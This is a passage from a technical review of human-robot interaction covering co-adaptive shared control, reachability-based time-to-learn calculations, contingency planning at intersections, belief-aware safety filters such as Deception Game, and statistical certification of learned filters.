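Hafs and colleagues tested healthy young adults, and a model of how those adults adapt may not suit other users. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, do not model the user. They treat the assistance as the dynamical system and the user as its controller, and ask what the user can make the system do.

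Their example is a robot that infers which of several goals a user has in mind and helps them reach it. It keeps a probability for each goal and adds the evidence from each command to the goal's log-probability. The longer a user steers towards one goal, the more probable the robot considers it. If each command adds 1.39 to the log-odds of one goal over another, as each push did in the pitcher example, after 20 commands the user needs 20 opposite ones just to return the two goals to even odds.

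Aronson and Short suggest multiplying the old log-probabilities by a number k below 1 before adding the new evidence, which has the same effect as leakage in adaptive control. With k = 0.9, six opposite commands are enough. They have not yet tested the change with users.

The analysis also shows that, in free space, no sequence of commands will take the robot outside the region enclosed by the goals on its list. The robot always heads for an average of those goals, weighted by their probabilities, so the user can stop it anywhere between them by shifting the weights. People do learn to exploit such systems. Earlier work by Aronson and Short found that users stopped the robot where they wanted by balancing its belief among the goals.

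The approach could also suit neural interfaces, in which a decoder turns biological signals into commands for a device. *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) studies systems in which the user and the decoder adapt to each other. For the user, the decoder's learning would be part of the dynamics they have to control.

### Stability and benefit

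When a person and a robot learn at the same time, they may reach a stable outcome that is not good for the person. With one learner, a stable outcome is at least locally optimal, but Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden note in *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics* that this guarantee disappears when each learner's objective depends on the choices of others.

In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had people play the prisoner's dilemma through physical movement. In this game, two selfish choices leave both players worse off than cooperation would. Pairs of people mostly settled on the selfish Nash outcome, but individuals who played both roles, using both hands, found cooperative solutions.

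Stability and benefit to the person therefore have to be proved separately. Chasnov and colleagues prove that L = 5/11 is a stable end point for the machine in their third experiment if its learning steps are small and the person responds optimally. The person's cost there is a fifth higher than at the Stackelberg point but a third lower than at the Nash point. So anyone who claims that a robot benefits people also has to say what they are comparing it with, such as a robot that adapts more slowly or one that does not adapt.

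Letting robots influence people on purpose has a good case behind it. Tian and colleagues argue that a robot's actions inevitably affect what people learn, even if its designer ignores the influence. The influence can also be welcome, since a novice operator wants to improve and a therapist may want a device to do less as a patient recovers. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), the robot can choose actions that reveal its capabilities to a partner who has misjudged them. Even the simple copying machine in the first experiment made people better off when it adapted quickly, with no predicted loss to itself.

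The objection is strongest when the robot's aims differ from the person's and nobody has told the person about the influence. In the third experiment, people could not see the machine's action or the rule behind it. The bar showed them their own cost throughout, so they could in principle have noticed that it was lower in the early trials, but the bar alone did not show that changes in the machine's rule were raising it. A patient who knows how λ works, by contrast, can at least ask the therapist to change it.

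Disclosure may not be enough, however. The cost map of Isa and colleagues suggests that people would need to know how the machine will react, as well as the current cost of each option. Chasnov and colleagues add that a person who learns to reason about the machine's rule may face a machine that reasons one level further. They conclude that the learning algorithms themselves may need limits where a machine's goals conflict with people's.

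## Computing what the robot could learn and how soon

A self-driving car waiting to turn left across traffic must infer whether an oncoming driver intends to go straight or turn. How long that takes depends on how clearly the driver's movements show that intention. Bajcsy and colleagues define the *time-to-learn* as the earliest time when the robot's estimate is close enough to the true value. They compute the shortest and longest possible times by treating the person's actions as the control input of the joint system.

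### Counting observations by hand

Suppose the driver means to go straight, and we want the robot to be 90% sure of it, which means odds of 9 to 1. Each action the robot observes multiplies the odds by the action's likelihood ratio, as each push did in the pitcher example. Here the ratio is the probability that a driver going straight would take that action, divided by the probability that a driver turning left would.

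If every action has a ratio of 2, a robot that starts at a probability of 0.5 needs four observations, which take the odds from 1 to 16. A robot that starts at 0.1 has odds of 1 to 9 and needs seven. With a ratio of 1.1, the numbers rise to 24 and 47. In general, the robot needs at least

ln(9 / starting odds) / ln(ratio)

observations, rounded up. If the ratio is 1, it never learns.

A driver who can choose between ratios of 2 and 1.1 at every moment can therefore make the robot wait for 4 to 24 observations. But the ratio usually depends on where the person is, which each action changes. Suppose a shopper in a narrow aisle can take a step with a ratio of 2, after which every step has a ratio of 1.1. The robot then needs 17 steps in total to get from even odds to a probability of 0.9. If the shopper instead takes a step with a ratio of 1 onto open floor, where every step has a ratio of 3,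 the robot learns nothing from the first step but needs only three steps in total.

Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018) found a similar effect in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, when they looked for the shortest series of examples that would teach a gradient-descent algorithm a chosen set of weights. On three problems, always picking the example that brought the weights closest to the target took 219, 241 and 310 steps, while planning the whole series took 151, 153 and 259.

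### Working backwards from the target

Bajcsy and colleagues plan over whole sequences of actions using dynamic programming, which works backwards from the desired outcome. The *target set* contains every joint state in which the estimate is good enough, for example those with a belief of at least 0.9 in the true hypothesis, wherever the person is. A function l(z) gives the signed distance from a joint state z to this set, which is positive outside the set and zero or negative inside.

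The set of permitted human actions is usually

U = {u_H : P(u_H | x_H, θ*) ≥ δ}

which contains only actions that someone with the true value θ* would take with a probability of at least δ.

At the end of the time horizon T, the value V of each joint state is l(z). One observation earlier, and at every step before that, it is

V^t(z) = min{ l(z), min over u_H in U of V^(t+Δt)(f(z, u_H)) }

where Δt is the time between observations and f moves the person and updates the estimate. The value measures how close the system can get to the target in the time left, so it is zero or negative if the system can reach the target. With a constant ratio of 2, a robot with one observation left can reach odds of 9 if its present odds are at least 4.5. With two left it needs 2.25, with three 1.125, and with four 0.56, so four observations are enough from even odds. The time-to-learn from a starting state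 z⁰ is

min{ t : V^(T−t)(z⁰) ≤ 0 }

This is the best case, in which the person helps the robot as much as the permitted actions allow. For the worst case, the inner minimum becomes a maximum, and the imagined person keeps the robot uncertain for as long as possible. Both versions require the estimate to enter the target set only once. The belief may later fall back below 0.9, so a robot that acts later should check that it is still confident.

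The calculation also gives the actions that make the robot learn fastest or slowest. Bajcsy and colleagues computed them for someone walking to one of two places in a living room, with δ = 0.15. The person reveals the goal on the left soonest by heading left immediately, although the most direct route starts straight ahead, and hides it by zigzagging. Roboticists call the first kind of motion legible and the second deceptive. Earlier work on legibility rewarded a path for being clear along its whole length, whereas this method minimises the time until the observer is confident.

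### A left turn across traffic

A car that isn't sure what an oncoming driver will do can choose a path that is safe either way, but it may wait much longer than necessary. In *contingency planning*, the car prepares one plan for each possibility, all beginning with the same movements. The plans separate at the *branching time*, when the car expects to know which one it needs. If it branches before it knows, it may be in a position from which no plan is safe for both possibilities.

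Bajcsy and colleagues calculate the time-to-learn for a driver going straight and for a driver turning left, then set the branching time to the longer of the two, the worst case. The formula in an earlier paper from the same group, *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019), uses the shorter time. That must be a mistake, because the car could then branch before it had identified the case that takes longer to learn.

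In the simulated intersection, the driver model had a constant speed of 6 m/s and three possible turning rates. The car observed the driver every 0.0891 seconds, and the calculation covered 1.782 seconds, or 20 observations, with δ = 0.27. The researchers compared the computed branching time with a fixed one of 0.3265 seconds and with a planner that guarded against both possibilities throughout. They varied both cars' starting speeds, the driver's goal and, for the planners that branch, the car's initial belief. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets. A negative gap means the cars overlapped.

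| Planner | Initial belief | Distance left to goal (m) | Smallest gap between cars (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both | n/a | 6.88 (1.14) | 0.73 (0.95) |
| Fixed branching time | Correct | 5.13 (1.89) | 0.19 (0.21) |
| Fixed branching time | Even | 6.10 (0.79) | −0.76 (1.19) |
| Fixed branching time | Wrong | 5.13 (1.89) | −1.55 (0.99) |
| Computed branching time | Correct | 2.33 (2.29) | 0.58 (0.77) |
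| Computed branching time | Even | 3.42 (3.13) | 0.55 (0.77) |
| Computed branching time | Wrong | 5.25 (2.88) | 0.54 (0.88) |

With the computed time, the car got closer to its goal than it did with the cautious planner, and its average gap hardly depended on its initial belief. A wrong belief reduced the car's progress but not its safety. The fixed time allowed only three or four observations, so each would have needed a likelihood ratio of about 2 to raise the car's belief from 0.5 to 0.9.

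Bajcsy and colleagues included the fixed time to show that branching too early is dangerous, and the comparison does show this. It doesn't show that the computed time is better than a well-chosen fixed one. The standard deviations of the gaps are also larger than the averages, so some runs with the computed time may have ended in collisions, but the averages aren't enough to tell.

### How exact the branching time has to be

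A planner that updates its belief and replans at every step can correct a poor branching time before reaching it. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) estimates the branching time as the robot replans. For each hypothesis, the robot simulates observing the path it last predicted for the person and counts the steps until its belief would be nearly certain. It uses the longest count as the branching time. This is a time-to-learn for one path per hypothesis, and it assumes that people follow the predicted path exactly.

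In simulations with a pedestrian and with highway traffic, every planner that considered both hypotheses failed in under 1% of runs, including one that always assumed it would be certain one step later. Better estimates of the branching time mainly made the robot more efficient.

Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024), in *RACP*, found a similar pattern at a simulated T-junction with two other vehicles. A car with a fixed branching time of 2.4 seconds travelled 91.3 m on average, compared with 91.7 m for a car given the true time at which it would become certain. But with a branching time of 2 seconds or less, the car could not always find a path within its 5% limit on risk.

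The car also has a deadline for choosing a plan. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) uses reachability to find how long a car can postpone its decision and still carry out whichever plan it chooses. For example, if learning could take up to 1.2 seconds but the car can wait only 0.9 seconds, no branching time is safe for every permitted driver, and the car has to slow down first. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends using reachability to certify a window of safe decision times, then choosing the most efficient time within it.

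With several people, a single branching time makes the robot wait for the person whose intentions are hardest to infer. In *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) give each person a separate branching time, which they estimate much as Peters and colleagues do. In 100 simulated encounters with two people crossing a road one after the other, this raised the success rate from 66% to 94%. Most of the remaining failures occurred when the second person followed closely behind the first or started moving late, which left the robot little time to react.

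### What the probability cut-off decides

The worst-case time depends on the cut-off δ. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a robot has to decide whether a pedestrian is walking straight ahead or in random directions. It starts with a belief of 0.1 in the correct answer, "straight", and takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to reach the required 0.9. In the slowest case, the pedestrian always veers off by as much as the cut-off of 0.3 allows.

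The cut-off applies to probability density because headings are continuous. Someone walking at random has a density of 1/(2π), about 0.16, for every heading, so an action at the cut-off has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.16, or about 1.9. If the designer doubled the cut-off for the same pedestrian, the ratio would double and the robot would need about half as many observations in the worst case. If the designer instead lowered the cut-off to 1/(2π), the ratio would be 1 and the worst-case time would be infinite.

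The cut-off does not correspond to any fixed level of confidence either. Suppose a driver model gives the three turning rates probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at every step. A cut-off of 0.27 excludes the third rate, which a driver who fits the model perfectly still chooses one time in five. This driver has about a 1% chance of making only permitted choices over 20 observations. The chance of choosing the 0.3 action every time, which might be what the worst case requires, is about 3 in 100 billion. The computed time is therefore very pessimistic for drivers who stay within the permitted set, and it does not apply to the many who leave it. One excluded action need not delay learning by much, and may even speed it up.

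A designer who wants a stated probability of success can start from the noise in people's actions. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Tung, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition under which a robot has at least a 95% probability of correctly inferring which object a joystick user wants. The derivation assumes Gaussian noise and nearly straight paths. The researchers then arrange the objects to satisfy the condition. In simulation, their arrangements met it in five of six scenes, and the robot was right every time in those five. With eight objects, no arrangement they found met the condition, and accuracy rose only from 25% to 54%. The guarantee doesn't cover how soon the robot decides, and in one scene the better arrangement raised the average time to a decision from 6.9 to 9.4 seconds.

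No cut-off helps if the person's true goal is missing from the robot's list. Bansal and colleagues simulated a person walking to a point midway between the two goals the robot knew about. The robot collided with the person when it relied on ordinary Bayesian predictions, but passed safely when it avoided every position the person could reach through sufficiently probable actions. In the intersection, a driver with an unlisted goal might leave the car's belief near 0.5 indefinitely. The car could protect itself by checking its belief at the branching time and continuing to guard against both possibilities if neither has reached 0.9, provided it still has room to do so.

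### How soon a robot can notice that its model is wrong

A robot that keeps a belief over β, the measure of confidence described earlier, also needs time to detect that its model of the person is wrong. Bajcsy and colleagues studied this in a simulated bookstore, where the robot expects a pedestrian to head for the door (β = 1) but allows for behaviour that does not fit its model (β = 0). The target is for the robot to assign a probability of 0.9 to β = 0.

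This time the researchers computed the best case and allowed every action, since a person who doesn't follow the model could do anything. Starting from even odds, the shortest possible time to detect the mistake ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds across 1,010 starting positions, or two to six observations at one every 0.4545 seconds. In the open space near the door, the pedestrian can reveal the mistake quickly by walking away from the door. Detection takes longer in a cramped corner, where every move that avoids the shelves could also be the start of a route to the door. It also took longer when the robot began with more trust in its model.

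These times are more reliable than the worst-case ones because they don't depend on a cut-off. If the robot's learning rule and observation rate stay the same, no behaviour in this setting can reveal the mistake sooner. A pedestrian walking at 0.6 m/s covers 0.5 to 1.6 m in that time, and the robot must tolerate this much movement while its predictions are still wrong. An actual pedestrian may take far longer to reveal the mistake, so a margin based on the best case is only a minimum. Bajcsy and colleagues recommend extra caution in cramped areas.

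Rearranging the scene could help the robot identify the user's object sooner. In a simulated kitchen, the arrangement that Tung and colleagues found cut the average identification time from 7.7 to 5.1 seconds.

### Choosing the starting estimate

The same tools can show where an estimate should start. In another bookstore study, the robot used gradient descent to learn how much weight a person gives to avoiding obstacles (w) and to reaching a goal (1 − w). Bajcsy and colleagues calculated forwards from each starting value of w to find every value the robot's estimate could reach, and how soon.

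Starting from an estimate of w = 0.9, the robot needed about 4.7 seconds to learn that the person cared mainly about the goal (w = 0.1). Starting from w = 0.25, it could reach any other value in under 2.2 seconds. The difference arose because obstacles blocked the person's direct path. Even someone who cared only about the goal had to walk around them first, which looked like a wish to avoid obstacles. A robot that already assumed such a wish had little reason to change its estimate.

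A starting value of 0.25 is therefore a sensible choice for this room and starting position, but it does not guarantee that the robot will learn within 2.2 seconds. That is the soonest any sequence of human actions could bring the estimate to the right value, and a real person may not produce that sequence. A guarantee would need the worst-case version of the calculation, with a cut-off on the permitted actions.

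### More variables and more active robots

The calculation needs a table with an entry for every combination of variable values, so it quickly becomes impractical as people are added. A second oncoming car would raise the number of variables at the intersection from four to eight, and at 50 values for each, the table would have 39 trillion entries. Mustafa and colleagues object to reachability-based branching times partly for this reason. If the two drivers act independently, the designer can avoid the large table by analysing each driver separately and using the longer of the two times. This method doesn't work if the drivers react to each other.

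Neural networks can replace the table with an approximation. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate results on test problems with up to 80 dimensions. The method requires the control input to enter the dynamics linearly. Bayes' rule generally does not meet this requirement, so the method would need changes before it could compute a time-to-learn. An approximate value can also be wrong at a state where the robot relies on it.

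The robot in these calculations only watches. The joint state at the intersection leaves out the robot's own car, so the driver model cannot include a reaction to it. A real car could edge forward to see whether the driver slows down, and might learn sooner than the computed best case. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) develops this kind of probing. Its robot calculates how much the person's expected actions in each state differ from one possible goal to another, since the person's next action is most informative where they differ most.

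## Safety filters that take future learning into account

Even if a car can estimate how soon it might learn a driver's intention, it has to avoid a collision until then. One common protection is a *safety filter*, which monitors the robot's ordinary planner and replaces a planned action only when that action could lead to the failure set. The filter relies on an assumption about what the person might do next. It intervenes too late if the assumption allows too few actions by the person, and it stops the car for dangers that almost never arise if the assumption allows too many.

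### Trust the likeliest hypothesis, guard against all, or count on learning more

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, describe a car approaching someone who is crossing the road and may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. For a version with made-up numbers, suppose the person moves towards the car's path once a second, with these probabilities:

| Move | Pedestrian | Segway rider |
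|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 m | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 8 m | 0 | 0.4 |

The car has reached the last point at which it can stop, and it needs two seconds to cross the person's path. It started from even odds and has measured two moves of 1 m, so its probability for "rider" is now 1/17, or about 0.06.

A car that acts only on the likeliest hypothesis treats the person as a pedestrian, who can cover at most 4 m in two seconds. It therefore goes if the person is more than 4 m from its path, even though a rider 10 m away could hit it.

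A car that keeps guarding against both hypotheses needs more than 16 m, because a rider could make two moves of 8 m. This is safe, but the car doesn't learn from what it observes. It still treats someone who has strolled for a minute as a possible rider, so at a busy crossing it may never go.

The remaining option is to take future observations into account. The robot ignores any hypothesis with a probability below a threshold, here 0.1, but checks whether the person's next move could raise that probability above the threshold again. If the car ignores "rider", the next move can be at most 2 m. But a move of 2 m is twice as likely from a rider, so it would raise the probability of "rider" to 0.11. The car would then have to consider "rider" again, and the move after that could be 8 m. The car therefore needs more than 10 m. If it had seen a third move of 1 m before deciding, the probability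 of "rider" would be 0.015, a move of 2 m could raise it only to 0.03, and anything over 4 m would be enough.

A car that dropped the unlikely hypothesis would also go whenever the person was more than 4 m away, but a person 10 m away could reach the car by moving 2 m and then 8 m.

Future observations also help a car that can still brake. Suppose the car has seen only one move of 1 m, so the probability of "rider" is 0.2, and the person is 13 m away. Crossing takes three seconds, and the car can still brake safely after the first second. If the next move is 1 m, the probability of "rider" falls to 0.06, the person is 12 m away, and the car continues. If the move is longer, the car brakes. A car that never stopped guarding against riders would have to brake after either move.

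### The game over physical states

Reachability analysis turns this reasoning into a game between the robot and an imagined person who tries to cause a failure. Let s(x) be the safety margin, such as the distance between the car and the person minus the smallest distance allowed. It is negative exactly in the failure set. The value of a physical state x satisfies

V(x) = min{ s(x), max over u_R of min over u_H in U of V(f(x, u_H, u_R)) }

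where U contains the actions the person might take. V(x) is the smallest margin the robot can guarantee from now on, against a person who answers each of its actions in the most harmful way.

If V(x) is zero or more, the robot has an action that keeps V at zero or more whatever the person does. These states form the largest set in which the robot can guarantee safety. A filter checks whether the planned action would keep the system inside this set and, if not, substitutes the action that maximises V.

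A parked car could satisfy this equation by never moving. Hu and colleagues therefore add a target, such as the far side of the crossing, with a function t(x) that is zero or more inside it:

V(x) = min{ s(x), max{ t(x), max over u_R of min over u_H in U of V(f(x, u_H, u_R)) } }

Now a value of zero or more means that the robot can reach the target without entering the failure set on the way.

The set U stays the same throughout the calculation. The car needs its 16 m if U covers everything a pedestrian or a rider could do, but it may be in danger if U covers only the most likely type. Many existing methods choose U from the robot's latest belief but then assume that the belief will not change again, even though the robot will keep observing the person.

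### The game over the joint state

Hu and colleagues replace the physical state with the joint state z = (x, b), where b is the robot's belief. Each hypothesis θ comes with a set U_θ(x) of actions that such a person could take. The robot guards against

Û(z) = all actions in U_θ(x) for any θ with b(θ) ≥ ε

where ε is the threshold. Without the target, to keep the equation short, the value becomes

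V(z) = min{ s(x), max over u_R of min over u_H in Û(z) of V(F(z, u_H, u_R)) }

The function F updates the belief as well as the physical states of the car and the person. The failure set still contains only physical states, but the belief determines which human actions the robot has to guard against at the next step and later ones.

The person's action now changes both their position and what the robot believes, so the imagined opponent may hide its type until it can force a collision. The robot can likewise choose a movement that makes the person reveal their type, if it needs to know the type to reach the target safely. Both behaviours follow from solving the equation, so nobody has to program them.

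The threshold sets aside hypotheses, whereas the cut-off in the time-to-learn calculation excluded individual actions. A set-aside hypothesis can return at any step unless its probability is exactly zero. Hu and colleagues use bell-shaped likelihoods, which are never exactly zero.

### The inference hypothesis

The guarantee depends on what Hu and colleagues call the *inference hypothesis*, the assumption that at every step the person's next action belongs to the action set of at least one hypothesis to which the robot gives a probability of at least ε. If this assumption holds and the joint state starts with a value of zero or more, the robot is certain to reach its target without a failure.

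The assumption can hold even if the robot misidentifies the person. If the robot takes a rider for a pedestrian and the rider moves 2 m, the assumption still holds, because a pedestrian could have done the same. It can fail only if the person takes an action that no remaining hypothesis allows.

Such an action is physically possible. In the example, a rider 11 m away can make two moves of 8 m and hit the car, although the assumption limits the first move to 2 m and the second to 8 m. This kind of violation can occur even if the model of riders is accurate. By the probabilities in the table, a rider makes two moves of 1 m and then one of 8 m with a probability of 0.016, so about one rider in 60 would violate the assumption in this way.

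A lower threshold makes violations rarer but slows the car. With ε = 0.05, the car still accounts for the rider at a probability of 0.06, so it needs 16 m until it has seen one more slow move. With ε = 0, it never stops guarding against any possibility. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing ε by testing the robot's inference on a large dataset.

### Five variables, solved on a grid

Hu and colleagues first tested a simplified crossing with a joint state of five variables, few enough to solve the equation accurately on a grid. They ran each policy through the same 1,000 simulated encounters, with random starting positions, initial beliefs and types of person. The threshold was 0.2. In a second set of runs, the person could also violate the assumption by taking actions that fitted only a hypothesis with a probability as low as 0.05.

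| Policy | Failures, assumption holds | Average time (s) | Failures, assumption violated | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the likeliest hypothesis | 11% | 4.49 | 16.4% | 4.54 |
| Drops unlikely hypotheses | 3.1% | 5.20 | 3.7% | 5.13 |
| Guards against all hypotheses | 0% | 6.27 | 0% | 6.26 |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 | 3.3% | 4.81 |

When the assumption held, the Deception Game policy was as safe as the fully robust one and took about a quarter less time. The policy that relied on the most likely hypothesis was only 0.24 seconds faster than the Deception Game policy, and it failed in one run in nine.

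When the person could violate the assumption, the safety advantage over the policy that drops unlikely hypotheses shrank to four runs in 1,000, which could easily be chance. The fully robust policy still never failed, because it does not depend on the belief.

### Eighteen variables and a deceptive pedestrian

The full crossing has 18 variables: seven for the motion of the car and the person, two for the probabilities of the types, and nine for the probabilities of the person's possible destinations. That is too many for a grid, so Hu and colleagues used adversarial reinforcement learning, in which one neural network learns to drive the car while another learns to make it fail.

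They again ran 1,000 encounters for each policy, with four kinds of simulated person. The first was an adversary trained to exploit the car's belief but held to the inference hypothesis, and the second was the same adversary without that restriction. The third was an adversary trained without any knowledge of beliefs, and the fourth was an ordinary person who walked to a goal with some random variation. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed and, in brackets, the percentage that either failed or ran out of time after 10 seconds.

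| Policy | Adversary, assumption holds | Adversary, unrestricted | Adversary that ignores beliefs | Ordinary person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the likeliest hypothesis | 40.7 (40.7) | 62.5 (62.5) | 5.2 (5.2) | 10.3 (10.3) |
| Drops unlikely hypotheses | 31.2 (39.5) | 51.3 (53.6) | 1.5 (2.3) | 6.0 (14.5) |
| Guards against all hypotheses | 22.3 (84.6) | 8.1 (84.4) | 7.4 (81.2) | 5.2 (54.5) |
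| Deception Game | 5.7 (5.9) | 36.4 (36.4) | 1.0 (1.5) | 0.5 (0.7) |

The Deception Game policy failed in 5.7% of runs against the adversary it was trained to handle, and in 36.4% when the adversary could act outside the set of human actions the policy was designed to guard against. During training, the simulator moved every human action back inside that set, so the car's policy was never trained on actions outside it. The robust policy failed in only 8.1% of runs against the unrestricted adversary, but it reached its goal in fewer than one run in six.

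Against the ordinary person, the Deception Game policy was the safest and the most likely to finish. The case for it therefore depends on how often real people violate the assumption, which these simulations cannot measure. Few pedestrians know what a car has inferred about them, let alone try to exploit it. The deceptive adversary is a worst case, and planning for it also protects the car from people who behave ambiguously without meaning to, provided they satisfy the assumption.

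In one run, the person alternated for 4.4 seconds between moves typical of a pedestrian and moves typical of a rider, which kept the car uncertain about which the person was. The car then turned left, and the person moved up the road to block it. In this model a rider can travel only down the road, so this move showed that the person was a pedestrian. A pedestrian could not get back down the road fast enough to cause a collision, so the car turned right and passed in front of the person.

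Hu and colleagues also tested a car with a badly wrong initial belief, which gave a probability of 0.92 to the person not crossing and 0.01 to each of the eight other goals, all below the threshold of 0.05. The person crossed anyway, then suddenly reversed direction in a way that violated the assumption. The Deception Game car still avoided a collision because it corrected its belief in time. The car that relied on the most likely goal hit the person after 6.2 seconds, and the car that had dropped the unlikely goals hit the person after 6.7 seconds. The robust car stopped and stayed stopped until time ran out. This was a single encounter, and the 36.4% failure rate shows that a car cannot rely on correcting its belief in time.

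### A neural predictor as the learning rule

Many self-driving systems use a neural network, rather than a list of hypotheses, to predict where other vehicles will go. Hu and colleagues tested their method with one such network, Motion Transformer, at an intersection from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset of recorded traffic.

At each step the network takes the last 1.1 seconds of traffic as input and predicts 64 possible paths for the other driver, each with a probability. The robot calculates the acceleration and steering that each path requires. For paths with a probability of at least 0.05, it guards against any action within 2 m/s² and 0.1 radians of those values. Each path has two numbers for the action and one for the probability, so the 64 paths add 192 variables to the eight that describe the two cars, for a total of 200.

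In the main test, the other car suddenly turned left across the robot's path. The Deception Game car had slowed early, and it passed safely. A robust car also got through but swerved more sharply, and a car that replanned around each new prediction crashed. From two other starting positions, the robust car left the road while trying to avoid the other driver, and the replanning car crashed again. When the other car followed its recorded path instead of attacking, all three cars crossed safely.

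The adversary had learned to make small changes in its driving that greatly altered the network's predictions. A planner that treats each prediction as final is vulnerable to such changes no matter how often it replans. The evidence is limited because Hu and colleagues tested one intersection and give no failure rates for it.

### Why a learned solution has no proof

The guarantee requires V to satisfy the equation at every joint state. A neural network satisfies it only approximately, and if the network overestimates V at one state, the filter can let the car enter a position from which no action is safe. The opponent used in training is also a neural network, so training may not have found the deception that would defeat the car.

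In the 18-variable crossing, for example, the learned robust policy failed in 5% to 22% of runs. An exactly solved robust policy cannot fail from a start inside its safe set, so either the approximation was poor or some runs started where no policy could guarantee safety.

Engineers can measure the approximation error only where they also have an accurate solution. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, put the limit for grid solutions at about six variables on standard hardware. They compared a grid solution with a value function learned by reinforcement learning for a five-variable racing car with no other driver on the track. The learned function marked unsafe states as safe at a rate of 1.45%, or 0.22% when the network received the car's position relative to the track.

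Another part of the proof no longer applies with the neural predictor. In the equation, the current joint state and the two actions determine the next joint state. Motion Transformer also uses the recent past, so its predictions can differ for two identical joint states with different histories.

### Certifying a filter by counting failures

If nobody can prove that a learned filter is safe, a designer can still measure how often it fails and bound the true failure rate. Lin and Bansal (2023) developed such a test for learned safety controllers that do not use beliefs in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. Hu (2026) applies it to the 18-variable crossing in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*. There, a filter overrides an ordinary driving policy when the planned action would take the learned joint-state value below a chosen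 level.

The designer draws N random starts from the joint states that the filter considers safe, simulates each one and counts the failures, k. The designer then finds a failure rate p for which

Σ (N choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(N−i) ≤ β

where the sum runs over i from 0 to k. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the true rate were p. If that probability is tiny, the true rate is almost certainly below p. More precisely, the procedure gives a false bound with a probability of at most β.

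For example, if 1,000 runs produce no failures and β is 0.05, the condition becomes (1 − p)^1000 ≤ 0.05, so p is about 0.3%. The 1,000 failure-free runs of the five-variable test could also establish only this bound by themselves. The bound can be calculated without knowing how the filter works. It belongs to *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that use errors on sample cases to bound the error on a new case drawn in the same way.

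Hu simulated 20,000 runs of 10 seconds each, in which the person followed a fixed adversarial policy and the filter's level was 0.1. Of these, 438 failed, or 2.19%, which gives a certified safety of 97.34% with β set to one in 100,000. The bound covers each run as a whole, not just each moment within it. This matters because a robot with a 0.1% chance of failure in each of 1,000 independent moments would fail in 63% of its missions. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) also pursues a whole-mission bound, using a different filter on beliefs.

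### The trusted inference region

Designers usually certify a higher level of safety by requiring a larger value everywhere, which shrinks the set of states from which the filter will operate. When Hu raised the level from 0.1 to 0.7, certified safety rose only to 98.7%.

Most of the failures came from wrong inferences about what the person would do. In 475 of the 20,000 runs, the person took an action outside the set the robot was guarding against, and 338 of those runs (71%) ended in failure. The inference hypothesis held in the other 19,525 runs, of which only 100 (0.5%) failed.

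Hu trained a classifier on a million simulated starts to predict from the starting joint state whether the inference would hold for the whole 10 seconds. Of 200,000 other starts, the classifier rejected 4.67% and misclassified 0.92%. Hu defines the *trusted inference region* as the starts that both the filter's value and the classifier accept.

Another 20,000 runs from within this region produced 107 failures, which gives a certified safety of 99.21%. The bound holds even if the classifier makes mistakes, because the sample is drawn from all the starting states it accepts, including those it accepts wrongly.

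The inference was wrong in 101 of the 107 remaining failures, so better inference would prevent more of them than a more accurate value function would. Failures with correct inference also fell, from 100 to six, so the classifier seems to screen out starts that are dangerous for reasons other than wrong inference as well.

The classifier also lets the filter operate from more starting conditions. At the same level of certified safety, the filter with the classifier rejected little more than the few percent of starting conditions where inference was unreliable, while the filter without it had to reject far more. This advantage would disappear if inference failed often, because the trusted region would then be small.

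### What 99.21% covers

The certificate applies to only one opponent policy, which is a learned approximation of the worst case, so a different adversary could cause more failures. In the *Deception Game* tests, removing one restriction on the opponent raised the failure rate from 5.7% to 36.4%. Hu argues that a strong adversary is a demanding test and that less aggressive people will usually cause fewer failures, which is plausible for ordinary pedestrians.

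The certified rate is also an average over the starting states the designer chose to sample. If the filter always failed from a particular 0.5% of those states and never from the others, a bound of 0.79% would be correct. But at a street corner where a tenth of encounters began in one of the failing states, the car would fail one time in ten. The starting state includes the robot's initial belief, so the bound also doesn't cover a car that begins with wrong beliefs more often than in the sample.

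When the starting state is outside the trusted region, the certificate gives no guarantee and the system has to refuse. Hu suggests handing control back to the driver or switching to a more cautious filter that a designer has certified for that state. A driver may need more time to take over than the situation allows, and a driverless car has no one to take over. The system also refuses in the situations where the robot is most likely to misread the person, which is when a driver might most want help.

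The standard procedure checks the region only once, at the start of the 10 seconds. Hu proposes repeating the check for longer encounters. However, the states a car reaches after 10 seconds of filtered driving may not resemble the random starts in the sample, so the 99.21% may not apply to the next 10 seconds.

### When people react to the filter

Hu's analysis also assumes that filtering does not change the distribution of interactions. The simulations ran with the filter on, so they include the simulated person's reactions to it. The assumption becomes a problem if real people react differently, or if the designer changes the filter after the test. For example, if the new filter brakes earlier, pedestrians may learn to step out sooner.

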